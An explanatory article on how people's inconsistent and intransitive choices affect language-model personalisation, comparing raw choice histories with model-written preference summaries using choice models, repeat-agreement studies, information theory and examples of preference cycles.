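# Inconsistent and intransitive preference choices: what a language model's written summary averages out and what it loses

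## Choice histories, written summaries and the claim that summaries remove noise

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People want different answers from such a model, and developers can personalise it by putting information about the person into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. This information may be a *choice history*, a record of the person's past choices, usually pairs of options with the chosen one marked. It may also be a *preference summary*, a short description of the person's preferences in ordinary language, which a language model wrote from the choice history.

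People do not choose consistently. They make mistakes, they choose the long answer on Sunday after choosing the short one on Friday, and they sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. One argument for written summaries is that they remove this inconsistency. Whether removing it helps depends on which kind of inconsistency it was.

### Two prompts for the same person

In the invented example below, both prompts end with the same request and differ only in what they hold about the person.

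| | Prompt with a choice history | Prompt with a preference summary |
|---|---|---|
| About the person | (1) Resetting a router: chose four lines over a full guide. (2) Explaining a contract clause: chose two sentences over a page. (3) Why sourdough rises: chose the long explanation over the short one. (4) Repairing a spreadsheet formula: chose the bare formula over the formula with comments. | This person prefers short answers that go straight to the solution. They have little interest in background explanation. |
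| New request | How do I export my calendar? | How do I export my calendar? |
| Instruction | Write the answer this person would prefer. | Write the answer this person would prefer. |

Three of the four choices favour brevity, and the summary keeps that preference but omits the sourdough choice. The person may have clicked on the wrong answer or may like reading about bread, and the record doesn't show which. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that pairwise data in general records choices without the reasons for them.

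The *summary writer* is the model that turns the choice history into the preference summary. The *reader model* predicts or serves the person's next choice from either the history or the summary. A reader model that receives the raw choices has to rely on *in-context learning*, which means adapting to a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. To compare the two prompts, researchers leave some of the person's choices out of both the history and the summary and count how many of these *held-out choices* the reader model predicts correctly.

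*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts of almost exactly this form, one with a heading for preference examples and the other with a heading for a preference summary. On a set of explanations for five levels of education, four pairs of answers took up about 3,175 tokens (fragments of words), while a summary from a specially trained model took up about 52. A summary this short is worth using for the saved computation alone, even if the model reading it predicts no better.

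Something similar is already in wide use. OpenAI says a background process draws on many conversations to build up what ChatGPT remembers about a person. The person can read a summary of these memories, which the company's help page describes as a high-level view that may not include every detail. The older system stored memories one by one, and OpenAI, as quoted by the technology news site Thurrott, complained that they could contradict one another, as with "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". But both statements can be true of the same runner, and a coach would want to know both.

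### The choice model and the claim

A simple model of inconsistent choice assigns each option a number and lets chance do the rest:

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_a − u_b)))

Here u_a and u_b are how much the person values options a and b. This is the logistic or Bradley–Terry model, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the most common basis for reward models, programs that learn from human comparisons to score answers. The probability of choosing option a depends only on the difference between the two values. It is 50% when the difference is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3. The difference can also be calculated from the probability P of choosing option a, since u_a − u_b equals the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). Someone who chooses the short answer over the long one 70% of the time values it about 0.85 more.

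A person's *stable preference* is the option they would choose most of the time if they faced the same choice repeatedly under the same conditions. In the model, this is the option with the higher u. The model also allows a person to choose differently when asked again. Their *repeat agreement*, the share of choices they make the same way both times, falls towards one half as the two options' u values approach each other.

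The argument for summaries is that if choices scatter around a stable preference, a summary keeps that preference and drops the scatter, leaving less to mislead the reader. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of recommender systems, says that summarising prompts can turn noisy or fragmented histories into stable, high-level summaries. *Effectiveness of LLMs in Temporal User Profiling for Recommendation* (2025) applies the same idea in its prompts, one of which asks for the "stable preferences that have persisted over time" and another for current tastes. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) sets the stricter task of compressing a set of pairwise choices into a few written principles from which a model can reconstruct the original choices as well as possible.

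The logistic model, however, assumes much of what the claim depends on. It gives each option a single u that stays the same at work and at home, from month to month, and whatever the alternative, so it treats any choice of the option with the lower u as noise.

"Noise" is also used loosely in this literature. Chen and colleagues use it for irrelevant or redundant detail that hides the preference. In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of assistants that serve the same person over years, about 20% of the behaviour in the histories does not correspond directly to the user's true preferences. That figure could be set because the histories were constructed, but nobody has a record of which behaviour reflects a real person's true preferences.

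*Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to find the odd choices in a person's history. A language model writes a profile from the full history, then the method leaves out each item in turn and deletes the one whose absence changes the profile most. The paper's example of a one-off, context-driven choice is watching a blockbuster with friends. But some people watch blockbusters whenever friends visit, and a system that has deleted the evidence will recommend the wrong film the next time friends visit. These people have a *conditional preference*, one that holds in one kind of situation and recurs there. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether models can handle such preferences. It pairs a situation that suits a remembered preference with one that does not, and a model succeeds only if it uses the preference in the first and ignores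 it in the second.

### What a summary cannot add

Information theory puts a ceiling on any summary. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures how far knowledge of X reduces uncertainty about Y, usually in bits; one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Let X be the choice history, t(X) the summary and Y the person's next choice. Then

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

This is the data processing inequality, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) state for any function t in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. It holds because anyone who has the history could write the summary from it, and so can do anything the summary allows. It still holds if the summary writer picks some words at random, because the random choices add no information about the person. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) gives the condition for the two sides to be equal,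 which is that the summary is a sufficient statistic. This means that someone who had read the summary would learn nothing more about the next choice from the history itself.

How, then, could a reader ever predict better from a summary? *Graph of Agents* (2025), a paper on compressing long texts for language models, contains a decomposition that answers this. Score the reader by the logarithm of the probability that it gave to what the person in fact chose. On average,

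score = I(text; next choice) − H(next choice) − reader's shortfall

The text includes the new request. H is the uncertainty about the next choice before reading any text, so it is the same for both prompts. The shortfall is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reader's probabilities and those a perfect reader would draw from the same text. A summary therefore beats the history exactly when it reduces the reader's shortfall by more than the information lost in writing it.

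Real models do not always pick up the preferences shown in a choice history. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reversed each user's preferences by swapping the chosen and rejected labels in the histories given to personalised reward models. On average, 85.95% of the predictions that had been correct did not change. A sentence that states the preference explicitly could help such models a good deal.

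Xu and colleagues explain this kind of gain with an encrypted message. The message and its plain text carry the same information about the sender's plans, because a reader with unlimited computation could turn one into the other, but a reader without it can use only the plain text. Decryption makes the information usable without adding any. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to what a given reader can compute. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data. A summary writer does something similar to decryption on a smaller scale when it works out from forty untidy choices that someone skips background explanation, because it makes information already in the choices easier to use.

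The summary writer may also draw on general knowledge about people. If a person likes bare formulas, it might guess that they also want computer code without comments, because many people like both. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) counts such background information as an input, and the output cannot contain more information than the observations and the background combined. General knowledge helps when the summary's reader lacks it or fails to apply it. But it can be wrong about this particular person, and then the summary will contain a guess worded as confidently as a finding.

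The value of a summary also depends on how its reader applies it. When Clifford and colleagues had a language model and a majority vote apply the same list of principles, the two agreed on only 73% of choices. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, accordingly measure a description's value by the number of examples the same reader would need in its place.

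Tests comparing summaries with raw histories have had mixed results. In *APeB* (2026), a test of personalised agents, replacing the raw history with extracted preferences modestly improved the results of two models but not those of GPT-5.2. In *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026), models were as accurate with a summary about 5% as long as the history as they were with the history itself. In one case, however, the summary focused on the user's main topic, art, and left out a remark about preferring modern formulations.

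### Two users with the same total

Suppose two people have each made 40 choices between a short answer and a long one, 25 on work tasks and 15 on leisure tasks. Both chose the short answer 28 times.

| Short answers chosen | Work tasks | Leisure tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 18 of 25 (72%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| User B | 24 of 25 (96%) | 4 of 15 (27%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

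The summary "prefers short answers" fits both users' totals, but it describes only user A. In the choice model, A values the short answer more than the long one by 0.94 at work and by 0.69 at leisure, and a single value of 0.85 is close to both. B values the short answer more by 3.18 at work but less by 1.01 at leisure. B's overall value is also 0.85, which does not match B's preference in either setting.

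The information limit lets us measure the loss. If we treat the percentages as true probabilities, the uncertainty about the next choice is 0.88 bits for either user when the kind of task is unknown. Learning whether the task is work or leisure removes 0.002 bits for A and 0.42 bits, nearly half, for B. A summary that holds only "28 of 40" is therefore nearly sufficient for A but far from sufficient for B. A reader that always predicts the short answer gets 28 of 40 right for both users. One that predicts short at work and long at leisure gets 35 right for B but only 23 for A, so splitting every history by situation just in case would be a mistake. A statistical test can help decide which histories to split.

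In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) represent each past choice as the preferred item, the rejected item and the context in which the person chose. They note that the context is often empty in recommendation data. When it is empty, a summary writer could tell A from B only from clues in the requests themselves.

Inconsistency in a choice history has three sources. A *choice error* departs from the stable preference for no recurring reason, such as a misplaced click. An *intransitive cycle* is a set of three choices that fit no single order, as when someone picks a short answer over a medium one, the medium one over a long one, and the long one over the short. A *context-driven reversal* is a choice that flips because of the other options, the wording, the display order or the situation. These can overlap, since a couple of errors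 may produce a cycle by accident. A reversal that returns whenever the situation returns is a conditional preference. User B's leisure choices follow this pattern, though they look like errors to anyone who sees only the total.

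## Random error in repeated choices, and how far averaging removes it

The simplest way to measure choice error is to show a person the same pair of options twice, without showing their first answer, and check whether they choose the same one. People who collect human judgements rarely do this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Choice histories from everyday use will also rarely contain exact repeats, so estimates of their error have to come from experiments in which people were asked twice.

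### How often people make the same choice twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the experiment closest to a choice history. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT accounts, one answer written with access to memories about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer 51 times (68%). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices (74%) where they had first called the answer "much better" and 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

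The researchers chose pairs that differed in substance, so near-identical answers are unlikely to explain these figures. But participants could answer "about the same", and a switch to that answer seems to count as a change, which would make agreement look lower than in a forced choice. If the 75 judgements were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 77%, but they came from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is wider.

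Much larger surveys give a similar number. In a conjoint survey, a respondent chooses between two invented profiles, such as two election candidates who differ in age, party and experience. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, by Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), repeated eight prominent conjoint studies and attributes much of the variation in the answers to random noise. Respondents who saw the same pair again moments later chose the same profile only about 75% of the time. King (2025), presenting this work in a lecture, said the evidence came from more than 13 surveys and 9,472 respondents. Tastes don't have time to change in a few moments, so most of this inconsistency must be some kind of error.

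Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found more consistent choices on a more serious subject. They asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person saw six of the pairs twice per session, over three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the patients' eight features favoured one patient, and less consistent when some features favoured each patient.

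These percentages can't be compared directly with the 68% for ChatGPT answers because they measure something different. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, two of their answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. At 6%, the probability is 0.89. The hardest kidney decisions were therefore about as unstable as the choices between ChatGPT answers, even though the kidney study had dropped everyone who failed an attention check.

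People are about as inconsistent when they label texts as when they choose answers. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had 16 annotators label 50 items in each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later, and 74.2% of the labels stayed the same. Consistency ranged from 69.2% for judging whether a text was positive, negative or objective to 80.5% for deciding whether an expression referred to anything. The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so labels for ordinary items would probably be more consistent. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) reports 74.5% consistency among 22 people who marked 96 texts as hateful or not on two occasions at least two weeks apart.

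Graded judgements suggest that many of these inconsistencies are small. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again later in the same survey with the responses swapped. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases and never moved by more than one point. These ratings measured similarity rather than preference. Still, a one-point shift matters a good deal when people must choose between two options, because someone near the middle of the scale will sometimes switch sides.

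Researchers who study recommender systems, which predict ratings of films or products, have long called this problem the "magic barrier". Suppose that somebody rates the same film five times and gives it 3, 4, 4, 5 and 4 stars. The best single prediction is 4, and its root-mean-square error, the usual measure of accuracy for star ratings, is still 0.63 stars. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) shows that collecting more ratings gives a more precise estimate of the barrier but does not lower it, since the barrier depends only on how much people's ratings vary.

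### From repeat agreement to an error rate and a ceiling

For choices between two options, a short calculation turns repeat agreement into an error rate. Suppose that a person has a stable preference and departs from it with probability e each time, independently of what they did before. Two answers match if both follow the preference or both depart from it, so repeat agreement is

r = (1 − e)² + e²

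Solving for the error rate, which is at most one half, gives

e = (1 − √(2r − 1)) / 2

If r is 0.80, e is about 0.11. A reader model that always predicted the person's stable preference would still be wrong on about 11% of the held-out choices, because the person departs from that preference at random that often. As long as the errors are random, no choice history or preference summary can raise expected accuracy above 1 − e, here about 89%.

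| Repeat agreement (r) | Error rate (e) | Highest expected accuracy | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 0.29 | 71% | "Slightly better" choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |
| 68% | 0.20 | 80% | All repeated choices in the same experiment |
| 74% | 0.15 | 85% | "Much better" choices in the same experiment |
| 80% | 0.11 | 89% | Worked example |
| 90% | 0.05 | 95% | Worked example |

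The ceiling is higher than the repeat agreement in every row. Two answers from the same person both contain error, while a perfect prediction contains none, so a good model can predict people better than they repeat themselves. This is easy to get wrong. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a model trained on other participants' choices predicted 72.8% of the "much better" judgements. Next to a repeat agreement of 74% that looks like the end of the road, but the ceiling is about 85%, which leaves 12 points to gain. (Researchers who simulate survey participants likewise score the simulations against people's own repeat answers.)

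Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, use within-person consistency to work out how much personalisation could achieve. They treat its potential as the gap between the accuracy of a model that ignores who is choosing and the consistency of the individual person. Of the three preference datasets they compared, two were synthetic and had a consistency of exactly 1 by construction. The third recorded human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. It contained no repeated judgements, so they entered its consistency as a question mark.

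They did suggest that human consistency "likely does not exceed 0.9", but this is an informed guess. It relies on Cronbach's alpha, a reliability coefficient for questionnaires whose desirable range is 0.7 to 0.9. Alpha does not measure the share of choices that a person repeats. In most of the repeat experiments above, consistency was well below 0.9.

The possible gain from personalisation also depends on what the 0.9 measures. In the Reddit data, the majority choice matched each of five annotators between 81% and 87% of the time. If 0.9 is the ceiling on agreement with an annotator, personalisation could add 3 to 9 percentage points. If it is the repeat agreement, the ceiling is 95% and personalisation could add 8 to 14 points.

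The formula assumes that every choice has the same error rate, but people wavered more over "slightly better" answers and over the harder kidney pairs. Suppose that somebody never errs on half of the pairs and tosses a coin on the other half. Their repeat agreement is 75%, from which the formula gives a ceiling of 85%. The true ceiling is 75%, because nobody can predict the coin tosses. Uneven error rates always make the formula overestimate the ceiling, so the figure it gives from average repeat agreement is the highest the true ceiling could be.

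The assumption that errors are independent is just as doubtful. A person who remembers their first answer, or misreads the same sentence twice, will repeat an answer even if it is wrong, and the formula will then understate e. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues found that most papers with repeated judgments had collected them within one session, when people remember their first answers best. Two papers that varied the interval found more inconsistency after longer gaps. But people may also change their minds during a longer gap, and the formula counts a changed mind as an error.

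One annotator in the hate speech experiment repeated only 20% of their labels. Under the formula, r cannot fall below one half, and 96 coin tosses would almost never produce a result this low. The inconsistency was therefore systematic, and an error rate would describe it poorly. Perhaps this person read the question as its opposite in one of the two sessions.

### What a majority recovers

Averaging works because errors that occur independently tend to fall on different choices. If a person makes an odd number n of choices that all bear on one preference, the majority points the right way with probability

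P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) (1 − e)^k e^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k choices out of n.

| Error rate | 1 choice | 3 choices | 9 choices | 25 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80% | 90% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 78% | 90% | 98% |
| 0.45 | 55% | 57% | 62% | 69% |

With an error rate of 0.30, nine choices are enough for 90% confidence. With 0.45 it takes about 160, more than most people will ever make on one point of taste. Even a summary writer that counts correctly will therefore often get a very noisy preference wrong from a long history, though a modest history is enough for a moderately noisy one.

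When the error rate is 0.30, even someone who knows a person's true preference can predict their next choice only 70% of the time. A single earlier choice predicts the next one 58% of the time, the majority of nine choices 66%, and the majority of 25 about 69%. Most of the improvement comes within the first nine choices, so making a summary's description of the person more accurate after that will hardly improve its test score.

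At an error rate of 0.45, the majority of 25 choices gives the wrong preference nearly a third of the time, but a reader who followed it would still predict 52% of choices correctly, against a ceiling of 55%. A mistaken summary does little harm if the person is close to indifferent. It matters more if they care a great deal and weren't paying attention, because they may pay attention next time.

In practice nobody chooses between the same two answers 25 times, so the summary writer has to pool choices about routers, contracts and spreadsheets and treat them all as votes on length. Pooling adds scatter that repeat experiments do not measure. Someone who likes short answers may pick a long one because the short one was wrong, and would pick it again every time. Counted as a vote on length, that choice looks like an error, so the error rate in a pooled history can be higher than the one from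 exact repeats. Only a small part of the history may be relevant to a given preference. Forty choices might include thirty that give evidence about length but only three that give any about tone, and at an error rate of 0.30 a majority of three is wrong more than one time in five.

People's written descriptions of what they want seem steadier than their individual choices. For *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers showed 530 people the description each had written about 22 months earlier of how an AI model should behave, and 488 (92%) agreed that it still represented their preferences. This is consistent with a general description averaging over many occasions. However, agreeing with one's own earlier description is a less demanding test than choosing again. A fairer comparison would have participants write a new description.

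The hate speech labels show the effect of averaging across people. The majority label of the 22 annotators stayed the same for 88.4% of the texts, while individuals repeated 74.5% of their own labels. If all 22 had shared one view and made independent errors at a rate of about 0.15, which their repeat agreement implies, the majority would have stayed the same almost every time. It changed more often because the group was split on many texts, where a few different votes could change the majority. Two annotators picked at random agreed on only 64% of the labels. A summary of one person's choices has the same problem if that person wants different things on different occasions.

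### Errors that all point the same way

Some people tend to take the first option displayed. Suppose a person prefers short answers but is in a hurry 60% of the time, and then clicks whatever comes first. When they read both answers, they pick the short one 95% of the time. If the interface always puts the long answer first, they will choose the short one in only 0.4 × 0.95 = 38% of cases.

More data now makes the conclusion worse. The majority correctly favours the short answer 23% of the time after nine choices and only about 11% after 25. With a long enough history, the summary is almost certain to describe this person as someone who prefers long answers. This depends on how the choices are presented. If the interface shuffles the order, the hurried clicks fall equally on short and long answers, the short answer wins 68% of individual choices, and the majority is right in about 97% of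 25-choice histories. The person still clicks as carelessly as before, but shuffling makes the errors independent instead of shared.

A repeat test can miss the habit of always taking the first option. If the order stays fixed, somebody with this habit will have a repeat agreement of 100%, and the formula will give an error rate of zero. The habit shows up as changed answers when the order changes between the two showings. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the sides on which the two patients appeared, though their stated reason was to keep participants from remembering the pairs. A summary writer could correct for the habit only if the choice history recorded the display order, and a record of chosen and rejected answers may not include it.

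Errors can also cluster without always favouring the same side, for example when a tired person makes ten careless choices in one evening. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then n choices are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, in the sense that their average is equally uncertain. With a correlation of 0.1, 25 choices count for about seven, and a history of any length counts for fewer than ten.

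Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistency in human feedback is often biased in one direction. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on people's judgements. In a dataset where people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the annotators scored them about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

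They take this as evidence against treating inconsistency as symmetric noise, and it is a serious problem for averages over many people. But it may not show that inconsistent people are more lenient. Someone who scored at random would average about 50, so if most of the prompts deserved higher scores, carelessness alone would lower the average. Either way, the average is biased, and adding more annotators of the same kind would not correct it.

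### What the scatter says about strength

Under the logistic model, the scatter we have so far treated as error to remove is also the only evidence of how strongly a person prefers one option to the other. The 70/30 split of the two users in the first section corresponds to a gap in value of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, while 55/45 corresponds to 0.20 and 95/5 to 2.94. The summary "prefers short answers" is true of all three splits, so it loses these differences in strength.

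The lost strength matters when two preferences conflict. Suppose someone picks the shorter of two otherwise equal answers 70% of the time, and the one with a worked example 95% of the time. They then have to choose between a short answer without an example and a long answer with one. If the values simply add up, the long answer leads by 2.94 − 0.85 = 2.09, and this person will choose it about 89% of the time. A summary that says they like short answers and worked examples gives the reader model no reason to expect either choice, so the model could only fall back on its general knowledge of what people like.

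The repeated judgements of ChatGPT answers are consistent with this. The error rates in the table imply a gap of about 1.7 for "much better" and 0.9 for "slightly better", so asking people how strongly they preferred an answer provided information that their choice alone would not have. Both values are rough because they come from only 46 and 29 repeats.

When someone has made only a few choices, how often they pick an option is a poor guide to how strongly they prefer it. A person who picks the short answer in 7 of 10 choices and one who picks it in 70 of 100 both have an estimated gap of 0.85 in log-odds, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.2 for the first and from 0.4 to 1.3 for the second. The first interval includes zero, so that person may not prefer short answers at all.

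People sometimes give answers when they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish this from a real but weak preference, which they accept can lead someone to choose A over B in 75% of contexts. One annotator in their data scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, an average of 53. A summary writer could report this as a mild liking for polite greetings, although the annotator probably has no view on them.

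Another difficulty is that the logistic model measures the gap in units of the person's own randomness. A 70/30 split can come from someone who slightly prefers short answers, or from someone who always prefers them but clicks at random 60% of the time, since half of the random clicks, 30% of the total, land on the long answer. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, by O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), allows for this when comparing direct choices between gambles with the prices people put on them. They see no reason to expect two ways of asking to be equally noisy, so their basic test of a stable preference requires only that the probability of favouring an option is above one half under both methods or below one half under both. A person who picks the short answer 60% of the time on a phone and 90% of the time at a desk passes this test, even though the implied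 gaps are 0.41 and 2.20.

Easy choices can help tell the two people apart. Given a correct answer and an obviously broken one, the person with a slight preference for short answers will nearly always choose the correct one, while the random clicker will still choose the broken one about 30% of the time. A summary writer that looks only at the choices about length can't tell them apart.

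## Intransitive rankings: error, changing preferences and true cycles

An inconsistent person choosing between two options can only switch between them, but with three options their choices may fit no ranking at all. Preferences are *transitive* if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In the logistic model, a person's stable preferences must be transitive. The same is true of any model that gives each option a single value, because if A's value is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's.

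People's recorded choices sometimes form an intransitive cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. The cycle may come from mistakes by someone with a consistent ranking, from a ranking that changes between choices, or from a way of choosing that really is circular. These can look identical in a short choice history, but they need different summaries.

### Cycles that come from error

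Suppose a person ranks three answers A, B, C and departs from that ranking with the same error rate e on each pair, independently. Their three choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles. The cycle A over B, B over C, C over A takes one error, on the pair A and C, so its probability is e(1 − e)². The reverse cycle takes errors on both of the other pairs and has probability e²(1 − e). Together they give

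P(cycle) = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

At an error rate of e = 0.11, about 10% of triples produce a cycle. This rises to 25% at e = 0.5, where the person chooses at random. Since a person with error rate e changes their answer to a repeated pair with probability 2e(1 − e), the cycle rate is half the rate of changed answers. A person who repeats 80% of their choices will therefore produce a cycle in one triple out of ten, even if their ranking never changes. Five options contain ten triples, so a history that covers every pair among them will contain one such cycle on average.

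At e = 0.11, the cycle that takes a single error is about eight times as common as its reverse, so cycles that mostly run in one direction don't show that the person's preferences are circular.

The number of cycles is also a poor measure of inconsistency, because a single inconsistent choice can create one cycle or many. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone who prefers the larger of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If the exception is preferring 0 to 2, the record contains one cycle. If it is preferring 0 to 101, the record contains 100 cycles, since every number in between completes one.

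### Cycles that come from changing preferences

Regenwetter and colleagues also tell the story of a student who meets his advisor three times a week and always offers her two of three places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). Over many weeks, she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time. The student begins to doubt her rationality, but she always picks the place nearer to the room where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day.

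| Day | Ranking by distance | A or B | B or C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A (2 of 3) | B (2 of 3) | C (2 of 3) |

Moods, like buildings, can produce a cycle. If someone has three equally common moods, each with a different one of these rankings, their majority choices will form a cycle even though their ranking in each mood is transitive.

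Whether the individual choices form cycles depends on when the person makes them. Three choices made in the same mood never form a cycle. If each choice falls on a different day and the moods are independent, the probability of a cycle is (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3, compared with 1/4 for coin tosses. A history of the choices therefore loses evidence if it omits the dates.

Changing moods about length alone can produce a majority cycle among short, medium and long answers only if the person sometimes ranks medium last, wanting either one line or a full treatment but nothing in between. If no mood puts medium last, then whenever the person prefers short to medium, they also prefer medium to long. So if they prefer short to medium most of the time, they also prefer short to long most of the time, which rules out a cycle. The same argument applies if they prefer long to medium most of the time.

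### Several people in one history

The arithmetic is the same if the three days in the table are three people. If three members of a household share an account and each ranks comedies, thrillers and documentaries in a different one of these ways, their combined choices favor comedies over thrillers, thrillers over documentaries and documentaries over comedies, each by two to one. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785 as a problem for majority voting. It can also arise when researchers pool the choices of several coherent raters and ask a language model to describe what "the user" prefers.

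Pooling can also hide cycles. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, gives an example with three options, X, Y and Z. A third of the group prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Another third has the opposite cycle, and the rest rank them X, Y, Z. Two thirds of the group then choose X over Y, two thirds choose Y over Z, and two thirds choose X over Z. A summary would rank the options X, Y, Z and sound reasonable, although two thirds of the group have cyclic preferences and therefore no ranking.

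### A rule that runs in a circle

Suppose a shopper choosing headphones takes the cheaper of any two pairs unless the prices are within £10 of each other, in which case they take the pair with the better rating.

| Product | Price | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | £60 | 9 |
| B | £52 | 8 |
| C | £44 | 7 |

A costs only £8 more than B, so the shopper takes A for its rating. B costs only £8 more than C, so the shopper takes B for the same reason. But A costs £16 more than C, so the shopper takes C because it is cheaper. The shopper made no mistake, did not change their mind, and will choose the same way tomorrow.

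Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called this kind of rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. "Lexicographic" means that one attribute is compared first, like the first letter of a word in a dictionary, and "semiorder" means that small differences in it don't count. His example was an employer who hires the more intelligent of two applicants, but goes by experience if their IQ scores differ by three points or less, because the scores are unreliable. This is a sensible way to treat an unreliable score, but it can produce a cycle because two differences small enough to ignore can add up to one that is too large to ignore.

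### Two conditions for transitive choice

People do not always choose the same way, so researchers need a version of transitivity that applies to probabilities. If P(AB) is the probability of choosing A over B, *weak stochastic transitivity* requires that, for any options A, B and C, P(AC) is at least one half whenever P(AB) and P(BC) both are. This means a person's majority choices must be transitive. The condition fits someone who has one ranking and makes some random errors, but the advisor violates it.

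The *triangle inequality* allows for rankings that change:

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

This condition holds for any mixture of rankings. If A is above B in 90% of a person's moods and B is above C in 90%, then both are true in at least 80%. A is above C in all of those, so P(AC) is at least 0.8. For the advisor, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly the limit, so she satisfies the condition.

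| Chooser | P(AB) | P(BC) | P(AC) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, error rate 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | satisfied | 0.80, satisfied |
| Three equally common moods | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | violated | 1.00, satisfied |
| The £10 rule, error rate 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | violated | 1.40, violated |
| A second advisor | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | satisfied | 1.10, violated |

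The second advisor is also an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, who point out that no mixture of rankings could produce his choices, however orderly they look. But a single ranking could produce exactly these figures if he made errors 10% of the time on two of the pairs and 30% of the time on the third. A violation of the triangle inequality therefore doesn't prove that someone has circular preferences unless errors are rare or about equally common on every pair.

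Satisfying it doesn't prove the opposite either. If the headphone shopper makes errors a third of the time, P(AB), P(BC) and P(AC) are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, the same probabilities that the three moods produce. A summary writer couldn't tell the two cases apart from pairwise totals, however many choices the history contained.

### How many people have true cycles?

Tversky looked for people who used a rule like the shopper's. He made five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Neighbouring gambles differed by 1/24 in the chance of winning and 25 cents in the prize. He showed the chances as sectors of a disc without numbers, which made small differences easy to ignore. A person who ignored them would choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better chance when comparing the two extremes.

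Tversky selected the eight of 18 Harvard students who leaned this way in a trial session, and had them choose within each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weeks. Six violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by his test. One student took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between adjacent gambles, but the better chance in 85% of choices between the two gambles furthest apart.

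Tversky's statistical test was wrong. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne corrected it in 1985 and found only one significant violation, yet at least 110 later studies still reported that Tversky had demonstrated intransitive or irrational choice. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) used a more accurate method and raised the number to three of the eight.

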